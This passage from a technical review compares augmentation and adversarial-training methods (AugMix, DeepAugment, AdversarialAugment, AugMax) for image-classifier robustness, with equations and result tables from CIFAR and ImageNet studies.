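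Training may also never include the distortion that causes an error. The released AugMix network was trained on two altered copies of each photograph in each of 180 passes through ImageNet, or 360 copies per photograph. A distortion that comes up once in 10,000 draws would be missing from all 360 about 96% of the time. DeepAugment makes only two fixed copies of each photograph, so it has even fewer chances to include that distortion.

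A network can learn to handle a corruption that is rare in its training images. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Impulse noise looks much the same on every image, so a network can learn to handle it from a few examples. An adversarial perturbation instead depends on the image and on the network's current weights, so training on one helps much less with the next.

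Calian and colleagues compared averaging and searching mathematically for two-class problems. Let β be the distribution of distortions used in training and α the unknown distribution at test time. They assume that β can produce every distortion that α can, that no distortion changes the correct label, and that some setting of the classifier's weights makes no errors. With unlimited training data, an idealised DeepAugment then reaches zero average error under α.

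With limited data, the test error depends on how much more common a distortion is at test time than in training. If no distortion is more than 100 times as common, an average error of 0.1% under the training distribution β can become at most 10% under the test distribution α. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker, who can use only the distortions that cause errors, however rare they are in training. Minimising the worst loss over everything β can produce removes this dependence on frequency, but it offers no guarantee against changes that β cannot produce, which include most pixel-level attacks.

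*ImageNet-D* shows how much selection matters, although it selects whole images instead of small changes to one image. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, recognised about 94% to 96% of the pictures before Zhang, Pan and colleagues removed the easy ones. A smaller version of CLIP, which they did not use for the selection, recognised only 21.9% of the pictures they kept.

### AdversarialAugment

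The method that Calian and colleagues proposed, AdversarialAugment, keeps DeepAugment's idea of distorting images with a damaged network but computes the damage to mislead the classifier. With φ for the normal weights of the image-to-image network c, δ for the change to them and θ for the classifier's weights, it minimises

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\nu\,\|\phi_i\|_2\ \text{ for every layer } i.$$

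ν limits how much each layer's weights can change, relative to their size. With the usual setting of 0.015, weights with an L2 norm of 20 can change by at most 0.3.

For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a small random change to the weights of the image-to-image network.
2. Pass the image through that network and then through the classifier, and compute how the loss depends on the weight changes.
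3. Move the weight changes in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink any layer's change that exceeds the limit. Repeat this ten times on CIFAR-10 or three times on ImageNet.
4. If the final image differs too much from the original in structure, blend some of the original back in.
5. Train the classifier on the result.

This method applies PGD to the weights of another network instead of to the pixels. Calian and colleagues used DeepAugment's two networks, EDSR and CAE, along with a U-Net trained to fill in missing pixels and a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that represents images with a fixed set of codes.

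Their clearest comparison of random and searched changes concerns corruptions. With EDSR and only the random starting change, CIFAR-10-C error was 28.35%, barely better than the standard model's 29.37%. Two search steps reduced it to 17.91%, four to 14.91%, and ten to 15.47%. Searching therefore lowers error substantially, and four steps are enough. Part of the difference may come from the size of the changes rather than their direction, because the random changes are on average only half as large as the limit allows. They did not test the network trained on random changes under adversarial attack.

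The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results under attack for EDSR, the most successful of the four networks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C error | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialAugment | 93.37% | 15.47% | 72.41% | 41.13% | 9.28% |
| With AugMix | 96.15% | 9.40% | 72.15% | 35.13% | 6.90% |
| With DeepAugment | 91.17% | 12.37% | 76.63% | 56.33% | 26.31% |
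| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 94.92% | 7.83% | 77.72% | 49.95% | 18.63% |

DeepAugment alone scored 3.46% at an L2 budget of 0.5, so the search raised accuracy by almost 23 points. At 2/255, the search more than doubled accuracy, from 23.55% to 56.33%. Clean accuracy fell slightly and corruption error rose from 11.94% to 12.37%, so the gain under attack did not come from better general training or better handling of corruptions. DeepAugment already uses a randomly damaged EDSR, which makes this a fairly close comparison between random and searched damage, although the second network distorts each image again.

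The search still protects against small pixel changes much less than adversarial training does. Six adversarially trained networks in the same study scored between 51.66% and 71.79% under attack at L2 0.5. The one trained with PGD at that budget had almost the same clean accuracy as the combination with DeepAugment (91.02% against 91.17%), but scored 67.06% under attack against the combination's 26.31%. The PGD-trained network's corruption error was five points higher. Both methods need several passes through the classifier for each training image, and AdversarialAugment also needs passes through the image-to-image network. AdversarialAugment is therefore a poor choice if resistance to small pixel changes is the only goal.

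On ImageNet, the improvements are large in relative terms, but accuracy remains low.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialAugment | 73.05% | 79.59 | 6.15% | 0.41% | 32.93% |
| With AugMix | 74.31% | 73.59 | 7.32% | 0.50% | 34.29% |
| With DeepAugment | 73.60% | 65.62 | 12.83% | 1.16% | 42.67% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 72.03% | 64.31 | 6.67% | 0.36% | 34.82% |
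| All four networks, DeepAugment and AugMix | 69.26% | 62.90 | 3.89% | 0.15% | 27.10% |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, adding the EDSR search to DeepAugment raised accuracy under attack from 0.71% to 12.83%, and clean accuracy and mCE also improved. At 2/255, this network still misclassifies almost 99% of images. The true accuracies under attack could be somewhat lower because the ImageNet attack was PGD rather than AutoAttack.

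Under attack at 1/255, the network with the best mCE in the table is less than a third as accurate as the most accurate network. Even when a search produces the training images, different combinations work best on corruptions and under attack.

### What the search can reach

Averaging cannot be the only problem, since the results of searching also depend heavily on which image-to-image network is used. With no other augmentation, CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at 1/255 was 72.41% for EDSR, 57.11% for CAE, 43.78% for the U-Net and 41.42% for the VQ-VAE. Searching can also make a classifier far more fragile. When Calian and colleagues added the VQ-VAE search to DeepAugment, accuracy fell from 60.16% to 1.60%.

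The number of adjustable weights does not explain these differences. EDSR has about 1.4 million, CAE about 2.2 million, and the U-Net almost 59,000, all far more than the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. But these networks apply the same weights across the whole image, so they cannot adjust each pixel independently as an attacker can.

The kind of change matters more. EDSR preserves fine detail, and small changes to its weights leave images almost identical to the originals. CAE and the VQ-VAE blur small images severely, which reduced clean accuracy to below 80%. Calian and colleagues suggest that small changes to the early layers of such a network may have a similar effect to small changes to the input. If so, the EDSR search would partly resemble ordinary adversarial training, which would explain why it helps against attacks it never uses.

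Perceptual adversarial training, another method they discuss, searches over pixel changes directly but limits them by a neural network's measure of how different two images look. Each method did better on the kind of change it searches over. The best version of perceptual adversarial training kept 33.3% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.0, while their own network that did best on corruptions kept 0.99%. But its error on CIFAR-10-C was 23.54%, compared with 7.83% for their network.

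Adding AugMix to AdversarialAugment often makes networks less robust. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell at every tested budget for EDSR, CAE, the VQ-VAE and all four networks together, and rose only for the U-Net. CAE's accuracy fell the most, from 40.92% to 15.22% at 2/255. On ImageNet, AugMix slightly helped the EDSR search on its own but almost halved accuracy at 1/255 when DeepAugment was also used.

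The order of the steps may be responsible. Calian and colleagues apply AugMix last, after the search. Shifting, rotating and blending the image the search found could weaken the pattern that misled the classifier, so the network would train on an easier image. They did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the U-Net.

### AugMax

Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and put the search inside AugMix. Their method, AugMax, still chooses the operations and their strengths at random. It then searches for the blending weights w and the number m that make the blended image hardest for the current network:

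$$m^*,w^*=\arg\max_{m,\,w}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(g(x;m,w)),\,y\big),$$

where g produces the blended image. The weights must stay positive and add up to 1, so AugMax gives each of the three chains a score and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function. Each search step raises or lowers every score by 0.1, and m by the same amount. The search stops as soon as the network makes a mistake, or after ten steps (five on ImageNet).

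If the three scores start out equal, each chain has a weight of 33%. If all ten steps then raise the first and third scores and lower the second, the weights become 47%, 6% and 47%. The search can therefore almost remove a chain from the blend, but it cannot create patterns that are absent from the three edited images.

AugMax adds a modest amount of training time. One pass through ImageNet took 5,264 seconds with AugMax, 3,622 with AugMix and 37,162 with adversarial training. The gains over AugMix are also modest. AugMax uses a normalisation layer, DuBIN, which keeps separate statistics for original and altered images and processes half of the channels one image at a time. With this layer in both networks, accuracy was 90.67% for AugMax and 89.74% for AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, and 66.35% against 65.02% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet, an 18-layer ResNet had an mCE of 82.56 with AugMax and DuBIN,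 against 83.08 with ordinary AugMix.

Wang and colleagues tested an attack that tries ten random rotations and shifts of each CIFAR-10 image and uses the most harmful one. Accuracy was 30.30% for the standard network, 54.30% for AugMix and 63.20% for AugMax. AugMix already includes rotations and shifts, so random augmentation helps substantially when it covers the attack. Searching for hard augmentations appears to help further, though some of AugMax's additional nine points may come from the normalisation layer. An attack with only ten random tries is weak, and the result is little evidence of robustness to small changes to individual pixels. Wang and colleagues report no results under PGD or AutoAttack.

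Making the training images as hard as possible does not work either. A variant called AdvMax also searched over the strengths of the operations and could distort the image geometrically. On CIFAR-100, this reduced accuracy to 56.61% on clean images and 38.65% on corrupted images, both well below the standard network's.

### Combining AugMix with adversarial training

A simple alternative to AugMax is to train a network on both AugMix images and PGD adversarial examples, so that each might cover what the other misses. Wang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet.

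| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.99% | 48.46% |
| AugMix | 78.23% | 62.67% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 60.94% | 47.71% |
| AugMix and adversarial | 61.68% | 51.39% |
| AugMax | 78.52% | 64.02% |

Adding AugMix to adversarial training improved accuracy by 3.7 points on corrupted images and 0.7 points on clean ones. But the combination scored 11.3 points lower than AugMix alone on corrupted images and 16.6 points lower on clean ones. Most of AugMix's benefit disappeared, probably because the network had become much worse at recognising images in general.

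Wang and colleagues did not attack the combined network, so the experiment does not show whether AugMix helps or harms the robustness gained from adversarial training. Liu and colleagues found gains from adding random edits and mixup to adversarial training, which gives some reason for optimism, though neither technique was designed for corruptions.
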